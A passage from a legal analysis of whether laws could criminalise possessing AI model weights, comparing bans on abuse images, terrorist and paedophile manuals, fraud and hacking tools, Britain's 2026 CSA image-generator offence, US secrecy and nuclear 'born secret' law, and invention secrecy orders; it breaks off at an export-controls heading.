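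The market argument seems easier to adapt, since a possession ban might reduce demand for dangerous models and so discourage developers from releasing them. But many open-weight models are free to download, so the people who keep them may pay nobody. The Court in *Ferber* also relied on production already being a crime nationwide. No comparable ban covers models, but Congress could first ban producing or releasing certain ones, then defend the possession ban as a way to enforce that law. Georgia made this enforcement argument in *Stanley* and lost, but the Supreme Court later explained in *Osborne* that Georgia's underlying interest had been weak. Preventing a mass-casualty attack would be a much stronger interest.

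The main worry about weights is what the holder might do with them. In *Osborne*, the Court mentioned a similar danger, that abusers would use images to seduce other children, but only as an extra reason for upholding the ban. In 2002, the government relied on the same danger to defend a ban on images made without real children, and it lost. The Court said the government can't ban speech for raising the chance of a crime "at some indefinite future time".

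The 2002 decision would also make it harder to ban a broad class of models on the ground that police can't tell the dangerous ones from the harmless ones. The Court rejected the equivalent argument about images. It left room for a ban if the government could show a "significantly stronger, more direct connection" between the speech and the crime. The government brought no such evidence in *Anderegg*. To defend a ban on weights this way, the government would have to show that particular models substantially help people commit serious crimes, and that they add to what those people could do without them.

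## Bans on possessing criminal instructions and tools, including AI image generators

Abuse photographs are illegal because of what happened to the child in them. Other possession offences cover files that might help somebody commit a crime later, such as a bomb-making manual or a program for breaking into computers. Model weights look more like these files. Parliament had weights in mind when it passed the newest offence of this kind, which covers AI image generators.

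These laws are difficult to design because files with legitimate uses can also help criminals. A chemistry textbook can help a bomber, and the program an intruder uses to find a vulnerable server is often the one the server's owner uses to test its security. Legislatures have dealt with this by making some offences depend on what the holder intends, and others on the kind of information in the file or on what its maker designed it to do.

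### Terrorist manuals

Section 58 of Britain's Terrorism Act 2000 makes it a crime to collect or possess information "of a kind likely to be useful" to someone committing or preparing an act of terrorism. The offence covers electronic records and, since 2019, viewing such material online. The maximum sentence is fifteen years. Prosecutors don't have to prove that the holder sympathised with terrorists or planned to help them.

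Read literally, the section would cover a London street map. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, gave it a narrower reading in *R v G* (2009). G was a prisoner with paranoid schizophrenia who had collected information about explosives and bomb-making. He said he did it to wind up the prison staff. The judges held that section 58 covers only information that by its nature is designed to give practical help to terrorists, so that anyone who has it needs to explain why. Street maps and train timetables are outside the section even if a terrorist owns them. (A separate offence, section 57, covers people who hold ordinary articles for a terrorist purpose.)

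The prosecution must also prove that the defendant knew they had the document and knew what kind of information was in it. The defendant can then raise a "reasonable excuse", which the prosecution must disprove beyond reasonable doubt once there is some evidence for it. The judges insisted that the excuse be objectively reasonable, and they did not accept G's wish to annoy the guards, even if his illness explained it. On that reasoning, a safe-breaker who downloads a bomb manual to open a vault has no excuse either, even though he has no terrorist purpose. Parliament added in 2019 that journalism and academic research are reasonable excuses, as is having had no reason to believe that the document contained such information.

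Section 58 comes closer than most of these laws to banning a file for what it makes possible, regardless of who holds it. But it probably wouldn't cover a general-purpose language model, just as it doesn't cover a street map, because millions of people use such models for ordinary work. It would be more likely to cover a model fine-tuned on bomb manuals, provided a court accepted that the model's weights "contain" the information.

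### Paedophile manuals

Section 69 of the Serious Crime Act 2015 similarly bans possessing "any item that contains advice or guidance about abusing children sexually". The maximum sentence is three years. Defendants have a defence if they prove that they had a legitimate reason for having the item, that they hadn't read it and had no reason to suspect what it contained, or that somebody sent it to them unasked and they didn't keep it for an unreasonable time.

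AI exposed a gap in this offence. In March 2023, the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds abuse images online and works to get them removed, came across a guide to making such images with a mainstream image generator. The 2015 definition of abuse left out "pseudo-photographs", images that look like photographs but aren't. The government's *child sexual abuse material factsheet* (2026) says most AI images would fall into that category, so a guide to making them was probably legal to own. Parliament amended the definition in 2026. It also created a new Scottish offence, which defines "item" to include anything in which a person has recorded information.

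The amendment deals with instructions that a person reads. Applying it to a model that does the work itself would be a stretch, because nobody can get advice from the weights without running them, and an image generator produces pictures rather than guidance.

### Fraud kits and cloned phones

Under Britain's Fraud Act 2006, whether possession is a crime depends almost entirely on the holder's intentions. Section 6 makes it an offence, punishable by up to five years in prison, to possess or control "any article for use in the course of or in connection with any fraud". Section 8 defines "article" to include programs and data held in electronic form. The act doesn't explicitly require intent, but the courts had already read such a requirement into an older offence of carrying tools for theft, and the same approach applies here. The prosecution must show that the defendant intended somebody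 to use the article for fraud, though it needn't identify a particular victim or scheme.

Almost any file can therefore be illegal to possess if its holder intends to use it for a crime. A list of 10,000 email addresses is an article for fraud if its owner means to send fake bank notices to those addresses. A florist can lawfully keep the same list to send out a newsletter. Innocent holders don't need a special defence because they lack the criminal intention.

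A person in England who keeps an ordinary open-weight model in order to write fraudulent emails already seems to commit an offence under section 6 by having it, whether or not the model is dangerous. But because the offence depends on the holder's purpose, section 6 does not cover a person who holds a very dangerous model and has no plans for it.

One clause of the American equivalent, section 1029 of the federal criminal code, punishes anyone who possesses fifteen or more counterfeit or unauthorised "access devices" with intent to defraud. The term includes card numbers and account codes on their own, so a text file with fifteen stolen card numbers is enough.

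Another clause, section 1029(a)(9), makes it a crime to possess hardware or software "knowing it has been configured" to alter a phone's identifying information so that the phone can get service without authorisation. The maximum sentence for a first offence is fifteen years. Mobile networks in the 1990s identified each phone by a serial number, and criminals used programs to write a stolen number into another phone so that the victim paid for the calls. In 1998 Congress removed the requirement of an intent to defraud because it believed hardly anyone outside the phone companies had an honest use for the equipment. It exempted the companies' staff and contractors when they are protecting the network, and a separate exemption covers authorised law-enforcement work.

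So Congress was willing to punish possession of software without proof of a criminal plan, but only for a narrow tool with almost no lawful users. A general AI model doesn't fit that description, though one fine-tuned to do a single criminal job might.

### Hacking tools

Security staff break into their own employers' systems to find weaknesses, using the same programs as criminals. This made hacking tools the hardest case for the drafters of the Budapest Convention, the Council of Europe's 2001 cybercrime treaty.

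Article 6 of the treaty requires member countries to criminalise making, supplying and possessing programs "designed or adapted primarily" for committing offences such as illegal access to a computer, if the person intends somebody to use them for such an offence. The treaty's explanatory report justifies the word "primarily" on the grounds that covering only programs built exclusively for crime would have made the offence almost impossible to prove, while covering every program that criminals can use would have included legitimate ones. Article 6 also exempts authorised testing and protection of a computer system, and it lets countries opt out of most of its provisions, including the one on possession.

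Britain's version, section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act 1990, covers people who make, supply or obtain a tool with the required criminal purpose, but it doesn't mention possessing one.

Germany's version worried people much more. Section 202c of its criminal code, in force since 2007, punishes anyone who prepares a data-spying offence by making, obtaining or distributing computer programs "whose purpose is the commission of such an act". A program has no purpose of its own, and a port scanner (which checks which parts of a computer will accept a connection) works the same way whoever uses it. Three people complained to the Federal Constitutional Court: a manager at a company that tests clients' security, a computer science professor who gave students such tools, and a private computer user.

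The court dismissed their complaints as inadmissible in May 2009 because none of them risked prosecution. It held that the offence covers a program only if someone developed or modified it with the intention that people use it for these crimes, and that intention must show outwardly, for instance in the program's design or in how its maker advertises it. Dual-use tools therefore fall outside the offence, even if they are especially suitable for crime. The security company also collected malware from criminal forums, and this malware did meet the definition. The court said the company's staff didn't risk prosecution for that either, because they weren't preparing a crime.

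The ruling is a guide to how a court might read "purpose" in a law about AI. Under the German test, an advanced coding model would not count as a hacking tool just because it can find and exploit flaws that a port scanner can't. A weaker model would count if somebody had tuned it on stolen passwords and advertised it to criminals.

### Britain's image-generator offence

The Crime and Policing Act 2026, which became law on 29 April, contains the most direct precedent for a ban on weights. Section 72 adds section 46A to the Sexual Offences Act 2003. The new section makes it an offence to make or adapt a "thing" for use in creating child sexual abuse images, or in "facilitating the creation of" them. It also bans possessing, supplying or offering to supply such a thing, which the act calls a "CSA image-generator". The maximum sentence is five years.

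The offence extends British law, which already banned AI-generated abuse images, to the models that make them. In its factsheet, the government justifies the offence by saying that offenders were already training off-the-shelf models on large collections of abuse images, or on pictures of one particular child, and selling the results to each other. The IWF found an anonymous webpage with links to models that reproduced the likenesses of 128 named victims. It also identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, an increase of 26,385%, which implies it found 13 the year before. The IWF (2026) has since reported more AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

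These figures are good evidence that the models do harm, but they don't measure how much a possession ban would reduce that harm, since these offenders were already willing to break the law on images.

The act defines "thing" to include "a program, information in electronic form and a service". Weights are information in electronic form, so a prosecutor would not have to argue that a file of numbers is a "visual depiction", as one would under the American statutes. The definition also covers the software around a model and a website that runs one for customers. A thing need only "facilitate" the creation of images, so it doesn't have to be able to produce one by itself.

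The phrase "made or adapted for use" in section 46A also appears in the Prevention of Crime Act 1953, which restricts carrying weapons in public. That Act defines an offensive weapon as an article "made or adapted for use for causing injury", or one that the carrier intends to use that way. A knuckleduster is made for causing injury, a bottle broken to give it a sharp edge is adapted for it, and a kitchen knife counts only if the person carrying it intends to injure someone. Section 46A keeps the first two parts of that definition but omits the part about intention. If judges read the phrase the same way in both laws, the possession offence won't cover an AI image generator that was neither made nor adapted for the prohibited use, even if its owner intends to use it that way.

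The phrase in section 46A lacks the Budapest Convention's word "primarily", so a court would have to decide whether it covers a model built for several uses, including this one. The phrase also leaves open whether the maker's private intention counts or only what an observer could tell from the product.

Section 99 of the same act, the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, handles the second point differently for "nudification" tools, which make fake intimate images of real people. Someone supplies a tool "for use" in this way if a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think so. A supplier has a defence if they took all reasonable steps to prevent non-consensual use. The offence covers making and supplying these tools, with a maximum sentence of three years, but not possessing them, so Parliament banned possession of only one of the two kinds of image generator it considered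 in the act.

In England, Wales and Northern Ireland, the term "CSA image" includes indecent photographs, pseudo-photographs and "prohibited images", such as some pornographic drawings. The Scottish offence doesn't cover the drawings, so a model built to produce only such drawings could be illegal to possess in England but legal in Scotland, at least under this section.

### Who has to prove what

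The prosecution doesn't have to prove that the holder knew what the model was for, but section 46A gives a person charged with possession two defences. The first is that somebody sent them the generator without being asked and they didn't keep it for an unreasonable time. The second is that they did not know, and had no "cause to suspect", that it was a CSA image-generator. Suppliers can use only the second defence, and people who make or adapt a generator can use neither.

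The defendant has to "prove" these defences, which in English law ordinarily means showing that they are more likely true than not. Suppose a man downloads an archive of 500 small image models, and one turns out to be a CSA image-generator. He says he never opened it, and the jury thinks his story is equally likely to be true or false. He is guilty under section 46A, although the same doubt would acquit him under section 58 of the Terrorism Act.

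Parliament could have written the lighter rule into section 46A, as it did in section 92 of the 2026 act, on obstructing people who have a duty to report child abuse. Under section 92, a defence succeeds if there is enough evidence to raise it and the prosecution can't disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. A court might still interpret section 46A as imposing only the lighter burden. In 2004 the House of Lords interpreted the word "prove" that way in another terrorism offence, to protect the presumption of innocence, but it did not rule that every such clause should be read the same way.

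Section 46B provides other defences. It protects anyone who proves that they acted to prevent, detect or investigate crime, or for criminal proceedings, anywhere in the world. It also protects members of the intelligence services doing their jobs, and people who work for or assist Ofcom, the communications regulator, in its online-safety work.

Internet companies get an exemption rather than a defence. A company commits no offence by merely carrying a user's file or, subject to conditions, by storing a temporary copy to speed up delivery. A host is exempt if it didn't know what the file was when the user uploaded it and promptly removed it or blocked access to it after finding out. The definition of a provider is wide enough to include a website where people share models. Such a site has no general duty under this section to test every upload, but it can't ignore a credible report. If a company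 commits the offence with a director's consent or connivance, the director is guilty too.

Section 69, on paedophile manuals, provides a defence for anyone with a legitimate reason, and section 58 provides one for anyone with a reasonable excuse. Section 46A has no such general defence, so a journalist or historian would have to rely on its defence for preventing or investigating crime.

### A general model, an adapted model and a researcher

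Someone who downloads a popular image generator trained on a broad mix of pictures does not possess a CSA image-generator, even if the right prompts could make it produce abuse images, because nobody made or adapted it for that use. The same is probably true if the training data contained some abuse images that the developer failed to notice, because including them by accident doesn't mean the model was made to produce such images. According to the factsheet, the offence "will not criminalise AI developers". The act contains no exemption in those words, so developers have to rely on the definition.

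A person who downloaded the model in order to make abuse images would still not break section 46A by having it. They would commit a different and more serious offence, with a maximum sentence of ten years, when they made the first image. A model tuned for adult pornography with its safety filters removed is a harder case. Its developer may know that some users will use it to make abuse images, which is different from making the model for that purpose. But a jury that saw how the developer had advertised the model might conclude that the adult label was a pretence.

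An offender who adapts the general model by training it on abuse images commits the making offence, and anyone who knowingly keeps a copy commits the possession offence. The illegal part can be small, because people often fine-tune image models without changing the original weights. For example, a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 weights. A common method trains two smaller tables of numbers instead, one 4,096 by 8 and one 8 by 4,096, and adds their product to the original layer. Together, the tables hold 65,536 numbers, 1/256 as many as the layer.

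The add-on file can't draw anything without the original model, but the words "facilitating the creation of" seem to cover it anyway. Under a law that covered only complete generators, its owner might argue that it was harmless by itself. The original model on the same laptop stays legal. If the owner merges the two into one file, the whole file has been adapted for the banned use. The law is less clear if a later owner retrains the merged file to draw landscapes. The section applies to a thing that "is made or adapted" for the banned use, and a court could reasonably look at either the file's history or its current purpose.

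Proving the purpose would depend heavily on evidence outside the weights, such as training pictures on the same drive, a revealing file name, a sales page, or messages between buyer and seller. Skala's "Colour" applies here, because the maker's purpose is a fact about where the file came from, and nobody can determine it from the numbers alone. Examiners can also run the model, but a successful test shows only that it can make abuse images, which many general models can also do.

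A researcher's legal risk depends on what the research involves. Someone who tests whether an ordinary model refuses requests for abuse images doesn't possess a CSA image-generator, but could break the older law on making images if the model complies. A researcher who keeps an offender's model in order to study it does possess one, and would have to prove that the purpose was to prevent or investigate crime. A researcher who fine-tunes a model to find out how easily offenders could do the same faces the most risk. That looks like adapting a model for the banned use, and people who adapt one can't use the defence that they didn't know what it was. They could also rely on the crime prevention defence, but they would have to persuade a jury of it after the event.

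The act partly addresses this problem through what the government calls the Technology Testing Defence. According to the factsheet, the Secretary of State can make rules that permit relevant organisations to possess CSA image-generators for an appropriate purpose, such as testing what the models can do. This would give testers permission in advance, but only if the minister chooses them, so an independent researcher without approval still has to rely on the defence in section 46B.

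### Whether the offence is in force

Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* takes effect in England and Wales on a date that the Secretary of State sets by regulations. The Scottish Ministers and Northern Ireland's Department of Justice set the dates for the parallel offences in their jurisdictions. In late August 2026, the official statute website still marked all three offences as "prospective", meaning not in force. The ban on supplying nudification tools, by contrast, has applied since 29 June, and the Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gave the police guidance on it in October.

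TSO's *Daily List no. 167* (2026), a catalogue of official publications, lists a second set of commencement regulations issued on 27 August. Some of the act's other possession offences came into force on 6 November. It is unclear whether section 72 is also in force, and there are no known prosecutions under it.

When the section 46A offence starts, people who already have these models will probably have to delete them. In its guidance on the November offences, which concern certain kinds of pornography, the Ministry of Justice (2026) says that "possession is a continuing act", so anyone who had a banned image needed to get rid of it before the start date. The ministry thinks possession will generally mean custody or control, including of a file in a cloud account. Nothing in section 46A suggests a different approach for models. A future ban on weights with no exception for existing copies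 would therefore criminalise everyone who had lawfully downloaded the model and still had it when the ban took effect.

Few other places have gone as far. The Texas and Wyoming laws are aimed at people who train or develop these systems. In the European Union, a ban on AI-generated non-consensual intimate content and child abuse material took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The AI Act's prohibitions generally apply to putting a system on the market, putting it into service or using it, not to keeping a file. Britain may extend the idea to other subjects. Jonathan Hall, the government's independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, suggested in a 2025 report that ministers consider an offence of creating or possessing a computer program designed to stir up hatred.

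### The test under Article 10

British courts test acts of Parliament against the European Convention on Human Rights. Article 10 of the convention protects freedom of expression, including the freedom to "receive and impart information and ideas", but allows restrictions that meet three conditions. The law must be clear enough for people to foresee what it forbids. It must serve one of the article's listed aims, such as preventing crime or protecting the rights of others. And it must be "necessary in a democratic society", meaning that it meets a pressing social need and is proportionate. If an act fails this test, judges first try to interpret it in a way that complies. If they can't, they can declare it incompatible, but it stays in force until Parliament or ministers change it.

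The European Court of Human Rights has applied this test to section 58. A second defendant, whose appeal the House of Lords had heard together with G's, complained that the offence was too vague and violated his freedom to receive information. In *Jobe v United Kingdom* (2011), the court rejected the complaint at the first stage as manifestly ill-founded. It thought the section struck a fair balance because it banned possessing such material only without a reasonable excuse.

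Section 46A would probably survive an Article 10 challenge too. Protecting children is among the strongest aims a government can offer, and a model built for making abuse images has almost no legitimate users. A court might not need to decide whether weights are "information" under Article 10, since the restriction would be easy to justify either way. The section's weak point is that it has no general excuse. A journalist convicted for examining one of these models could argue that *Jobe* depended on that safeguard, and a court could answer by reading the crime-prevention defence generously.

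A British ban on a powerful general-purpose model would be harder to defend. The government would have to show that taking the model away from thousands of lawful users was proportionate to the risk from a few dangerous ones. The reasoning in *Jobe* suggests that its case would be considerably stronger if the law excused people who had a legitimate reason to hold the model.

### What a purpose test leaves out

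Section 46A shows that a legislature can sensibly make it a crime to possess a file of weights. Parliament did so in a few lines, using a phrase it had first applied to weapons in 1953. Legislators could copy the drafting for other harms. An offence of possessing a thing "made or adapted for use for" creating malware or designing biological weapons would be easy to write, and would cover models that someone had fine-tuned for those purposes.

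A law that bans only models designed for a crime, like the DMCA's ban on tools designed for circumvention, would miss the capable general-purpose models that worry governments most, because nobody built them for that purpose. The purpose test works fairly well for abuse images because offenders seem to need, or at least want, specialised models. A ban on specialised models achieves less when general models can do more without tuning.

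The purpose test in section 46A protects ordinary developers and users without anyone having to measure what a model can do. If Parliament instead banned models capable of a certain kind of harm, the law would need a measured threshold and some way for a person who downloads a file to know which side of it the file is on. A capability test would also weaken the case for putting the burden of proof on the holder. It is fairly reasonable to expect someone who has a model built for abuse images to explain why, but having a model that is good at chemistry is not suspicious.

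## State secrets: classified files and nuclear data

Secrecy laws cover files whose contents a government wants to keep from other people. American law makes it a crime to keep some of these files, even without showing them to anyone. A separate law treats certain nuclear information as secret from the moment it exists, including information that private citizens work out.

### Keeping a defence document

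A person can violate section 793(e) of the federal criminal code, part of the Espionage Act of 1917, without spying. The section applies to anyone who has "unauthorized possession" of a document "relating to the national defense". That person commits a crime by willfully passing the document to someone who isn't entitled to it, or by willfully keeping it and failing to deliver it to an official who is. The maximum sentence is ten years.

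Congress added this clause in 1950. Justice White explained in *New York Times v United States* that, before then, unauthorised holders faced no penalty for keeping a document unless someone demanded it back. A neighbouring clause still requires such a demand for lawful holders, but unauthorised holders must now hand the document over without being asked.

The Supreme Court decided in 1941 that "national defense" covers military matters and preparedness in general. Later courts excluded information that is already public. In 1945, for example, an appeals court overturned the espionage conviction of Edmund Heine, who had used public sources to compile reports for Germany on the American aircraft industry. The holder must also act "willfully", which courts generally take to mean knowing that keeping the document was illegal. This protects people who don't know what they have. If the charge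 concerns "information" rather than a document, the prosecution must also show that the holder had reason to believe the information could injure the United States or help a foreign country.

Congress wrote the clause with paper documents in mind. Returning a stolen map means giving it up, but someone who emails a stolen file back to the Pentagon still has their own copies and would have to delete them to stop retaining the file.

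### Why a "Secret" stamp is not enough

Georgetown Law points out that the word "classified" does not appear in section 793(e). Classification is a system of rules for the executive branch, which President Obama last restated in a 2009 executive order. Unlike members of the public, officials and contractors with security clearances have agreed to follow those rules. Under the statute, a jury has to decide whether a document relates to the national defence, and a classification stamp is only evidence that it does. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a legal analysis of possible AI controls, goes further than the statute by treating all classified information as national defence information.

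Section 1924 does use the word "classified", but it applies only to federal officials, employees, contractors and consultants. They commit a crime if they knowingly remove classified material without authority and intend to keep it somewhere unauthorised. The maximum sentence is five years. If an analyst takes home a classified memo about trade talks and a houseguest pockets it, the analyst may have violated section 1924, but the guest hasn't. The guest may not have violated section 793(e) either, because the memo might not relate to defence.

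Prosecutors often use the two laws together. Jack Teixeira, a member of the Air National Guard, shared secret assessments of the war in Ukraine in chat rooms on Discord. As Mark and Scher recount, the government charged him in 2023 under both the Espionage Act and the law against removing and retaining classified material. He pleaded guilty the next year to willfully keeping and transmitting defence information.

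### Newspapers and ordinary readers

In June 1971, *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* published parts of the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of American decisions about Vietnam. The government asked the courts to stop them. In *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled six to three that the government had not met the "heavy burden" of justifying a prior restraint. Justice Potter Stewart thought that publishing some of the documents would harm the country, but he voted for the newspapers, writing that he could not say disclosure would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage".

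The ruling did not give the newspapers a right to keep the documents. White, who also voted for the newspapers, listed section 793(e) among the laws the government might use against them afterwards. The government instead prosecuted Daniel Ellsberg, who had leaked the papers, and a judge threw out that case in 1973 because of government misconduct.

*Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001) gives more protection to people who receive information that someone else obtained illegally. An unknown person intercepted a mobile phone call between two teachers' union officials about pay negotiations. A radio host, Frederick Vopper, got a copy of the tape and played parts of it on air, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Bartnicki v. Vopper*. The Supreme Court held 6–3 that the officials could not sue him. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press says the rule protects media that publish information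 of public concern and are blameless for the illegal act, even if they know about it.

A person who reposted stolen weights would have trouble using the rule from *Bartnicki v Vopper*. Vopper's listeners wanted to know what the officials had said, whereas most people who download a model want to run it. Also, two of the six justices in the majority joined only because they saw the holding as "narrow" and limited to the special circumstances of the case, and without them there would have been only four votes.

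Read literally, section 793(e) could cover a huge number of ordinary readers. People who saved defence-related cables from WikiLeaks in 2010 had unauthorised copies, and hardly any turned them in. The government told its own employees to stay away from the cables, but there are no known prosecutions of people who merely read or saved leaked files. Even leakers often avoid trial. Mark and Scher note that agencies tend to prefer internal discipline because a public trial can expose more secrets. No one has a legal right to this restraint, and a future government could abandon it.

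### Information that is born secret

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a category called "Restricted Data". According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Security Classification of Information*, the act continued the strict controls of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. The current version, from 1954, covers "all data" concerning the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons; the production of special nuclear material, such as plutonium; and the use of that material to produce energy. Data leave the category only when the government declassifies or removes them.

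Ordinary information becomes classified when an official classifies it. Restricted Data is classified without such a decision, so lawyers call it "born secret". Zhang and Henderson point out in *AI “Born Secret”?* that the rule applies even to a student who works out the information independently. In 1976, the Princeton undergraduate John Aristotle Phillips designed an atomic bomb on paper using public sources. Zhang and Henderson write that the government classified his work and made it illegal to distribute.

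The act mostly punishes people who share the data intending to injure the United States or help another country, or with reason to believe it will be used that way. It also punishes acquiring the data with such an intention. A hobbyist who works out a bomb design and keeps it private therefore has Restricted Data but apparently commits no crime under these provisions. This makes the act a weaker precedent for a possession ban than its reputation suggests. However, the act lets the government ask a court to block a disclosure in advance.

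### The H-bomb article

The government used that power in 1979 against *The Progressive*, a left-wing monthly. Howard Morland, a freelance writer who had taken five undergraduate courses in physics and chemistry, had spent six months working out the design of a hydrogen bomb. He had no security clearance. He visited weapons plants and interviewed employees, usually telling them who he was. Morland and his editors thought secrecy was keeping the public out of the debate about nuclear weapons.

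In February the magazine sent the article to the Department of Energy and asked it to check the technical details. Officials replied that much of the article was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite those parts. The magazine refused, and the government sued on 8 March. Judge Robert Warren temporarily blocked publication the next day.

The magazine argued that Morland had only collected public facts. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, Warren (1979) found that some of the article's key concepts were not public. He added that an article can reveal something new even if many of the facts in it are public, because recognising the relevant facts and putting them together takes skill.

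Warren accepted that nobody could build a hydrogen bomb in a basement, and that a country would need heavy industry and talented scientists. But he thought the article could help a medium-sized nation avoid dead ends and build a bomb sooner. As an example of a dead end, he described French physicists in the late 1930s who did not fully account for the way neutrons released by fission cause further fissions. No nuclear physicist noticed the oversight for about a year.

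He then distinguished the Pentagon Papers case, in which the documents were about events at least three years old, the government had shown little danger beyond embarrassment, and no specific statute had prohibited the disclosure. He reasoned that a later court could correct the error if he wrongly blocked the article, but that wrongly allowing it could lead to nuclear war. Because of this "disparity of risk", he compared the bomb design to wartime troop movements. The Supreme Court had said in 1931 that the government could stop the publication of troop movements in wartime. He suggested mediation, but the parties didn't agree to it, and he issued the injunction.

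This reasoning is weak where it links the article to the war. The government claimed that publication would make other countries more likely to get the bomb, or to get it earlier. That falls short of Stewart's test, which requires that the damage "surely" follow. If a small, unknown chance of ending civilisation is enough, a judge can justify suppressing almost anything about weapons.

A researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found a report with detailed weapon-design information on the shelves of the Los Alamos library. The government said it had declassified the report by mistake, and in June Warren refused to lift the injunction. Scientists at Argonne National Laboratory complained in a letter that the government's court filings had confirmed that Morland's design was basically right, which outsiders could not otherwise have known. The Department of Energy classified the letter,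 but a student newspaper at Berkeley printed it.

Chuck Hansen, a programmer who collected nuclear information as a hobby, then wrote to a senator describing a design of his own and sent copies to newspapers. The *Madison Press Connection* published the letter on 16 September. The government abandoned the case, and the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed it on 1 October with a one-word order in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979). Morland's article appeared in November. The following year, the Justice Department announced that it would not prosecute anyone.

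No appeals court has ruled on the injunction or on whether the born-secret rule is constitutional. Parker (2009) writes in *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)* that Warren's opinion still provides precedent, but other courts don't have to follow a trial judge's preliminary ruling. Few other cases have tested the rule. Mark and Scher point out that prosecutors often prefer the Espionage Act even in nuclear cases. In 2008, for example, prosecutors charged Ben-Ami Kadish with espionage, although the documents he had shared with an Israeli contact included Restricted Data.

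### Secrecy orders on inventions

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government stop patent applicants from disclosing their inventions. An application has to explain the invention well enough for a skilled person to make it, so publishing one can help an enemy. The Patent Office screens applications and sends sensitive ones to defence agencies. If an agency head decides that publication would harm national security, the office must issue a secrecy order (Federal Register notice, 2025). The inventor then can't get the patent or disclose the invention. An inventor who violates the order can face two years in prison, a $10,000 fine and the loss of the patent.

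The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity* reports 6,471 secrecy orders in effect at the end of fiscal year 2024, of which 356 were new that year, up from 125 new orders the year before. In *Your patent sucks*, the patent attorney Hansen (2026) gives a more recent total of 6,543.

Most secrecy orders cover inventions that the government owns or paid for. Nestor (2026) calculates in *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* that private inventors received an average of 15 new orders a year over five years. They get little warning because the list of sensitive technologies is classified. The last readable version, from 1971, included inflatable boats and solar generators.

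Nestor argues that these secrecy orders may be unconstitutional prior restraints. Inventors rarely challenge them in court, and the Federation of American Scientists (2013) knew of no First Amendment challenge to an order on a private inventor. An inventor can petition for release, but may not know why the agency objected. In peacetime, each order expires after a year unless the agency renews it, which it can do any number of times.

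A patent secrecy order forbids disclosure but lets the inventor keep the invention. It also requires a patent application, so it wouldn't affect a developer who trains a model and posts the weights without seeking a patent. Even an applicant may have already published the idea, since American law lets inventors file up to a year after publishing. Nestor thinks this makes the orders less effective, because an agency can't make a published idea secret again.

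### Stolen, private and public weights

Existing law fits stolen government weights best. Suppose the Air Force trains a model on secret radar data, and a contractor copies the weights and gives them to a friend. If the friend knows what the file is and keeps it, section 793(e) seems to apply. The prosecution has to prove that the file's contents relate to defence and that the friend knowingly kept it without authority, but not what the model can do. A copy with rounded weights would still contain the secret.

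State secrets laws apply less clearly to weights stolen from a private laboratory. A company's model does not become a defence document just because someone could misuse it, although one built for a classified military project might qualify. Prosecutors would probably use the Economic Espionage Act of 1996, which makes it a crime to knowingly possess a stolen trade secret. For ordinary commercial theft, they must also prove that the holder intended the secret to benefit someone other than its owner, and intended or knew that the owner would be harmed. They might therefore be unable to convict a collector who only wanted a copy.

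A developer who trains a model privately and lawfully has stolen nothing, so a ban on possessing the model would need a new statute. Congress could follow the Atomic Energy Act, which defines a dangerous subject and restricts information about it as soon as the information exists, making it "born secret." Zhang and Henderson, however, think the act may already apply to some models. In their view, open weights might be born secret if they contain nuclear weapons information that the public can retrieve. The weights of a closed model might not be, because its operator can filter the answers. In that case, only the answers would be secret.

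Warren's reasoning about Morland supports Zhang and Henderson's argument, because a language model that assembles a bomb design from scattered public texts does roughly what Morland did. They also note that Warren took the editors' "reason to believe" almost for granted once he had found the data dangerous. They suggest that courts could treat AI companies the same way, especially companies that have publicly warned about nuclear risks from their models. That would discourage developers from giving such warnings. The theory covers only nuclear information, so it would not apply to models that are dangerous in other ways.

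These laws are hardest to apply to weights that are already public. Section 793(e) protects information that the government has kept secret, and in Heine's case even a man working for Germany could lawfully compile public facts. The text of the Atomic Energy Act is stricter, since publication alone doesn't remove data from the restricted category, but in 1979 the government dropped its case against The Progressive after a local newspaper printed a letter about hydrogen bomb design. Export law also excludes published material. To ban people from keeping weights that thousands had lawfully downloaded, the government could not rely on secrecy and would have to argue that the file is dangerous even though everyone can get it.

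### The nuclear model for AI

Mark and Scher favour classifying research on methods for building advanced AI models, and they describe the Atomic Energy Act as a "ready precedent" for doing so. They also favour requiring government approval before developers release a model. Neither proposal would ban possessing weights, though a law could combine them with such a ban. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies catastrophic risks from AI. The institute's page for the project, *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark, 2025), describes the analysis as "a starting point for future work".

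Mark and Scher raise strong objections to their own idea. Classifying research would probably lead to prior restraints, and the government would need hard evidence to satisfy Stewart's test. In 1979 people already knew what a hydrogen bomb could do, but Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025 that AI had caused no comparable destruction. They added that no clear precedent allows a prior restraint based on a speculative risk, even an existential one. They expect weights to get less constitutional protection than research papers, so a restriction on weights alone might face a milder test.

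Enforcement would also be harder. Secrecy was never the only barrier to nuclear weapons, because a country with a perfect bomb design still needs plutonium or enriched uranium. AI needs computer chips, which are much easier to buy, and someone who already has the weights needs far fewer of them than the developer used for training. This makes a leaked weights file more immediately useful than Morland's article was, which is an argument for controlling it, but it also leaves the government fewer ways to stop a person who has the file. Zhang and Henderson doubt that restricting information is the right approach if ordinary people can get models that reconstruct nuclear secrets. They suggest concentrating on later steps, which for nuclear weapons could mean guarding the plutonium.

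## Export controls: from encryption software to AI models

Export controls apply to many unclassified files. An American engineer can lawfully keep the plans for a satellite part at home but commit a crime by emailing them to a supplier in Shanghai. The American government has tried twice to extend these controls to AI models. In January 2025 it restricted the weights of the largest "closed" models, whose developers do not publish the weights. In June 2026 it restricted foreigners' use of two models made by the American company Anthropic.

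### Lists, licences and deemed exports

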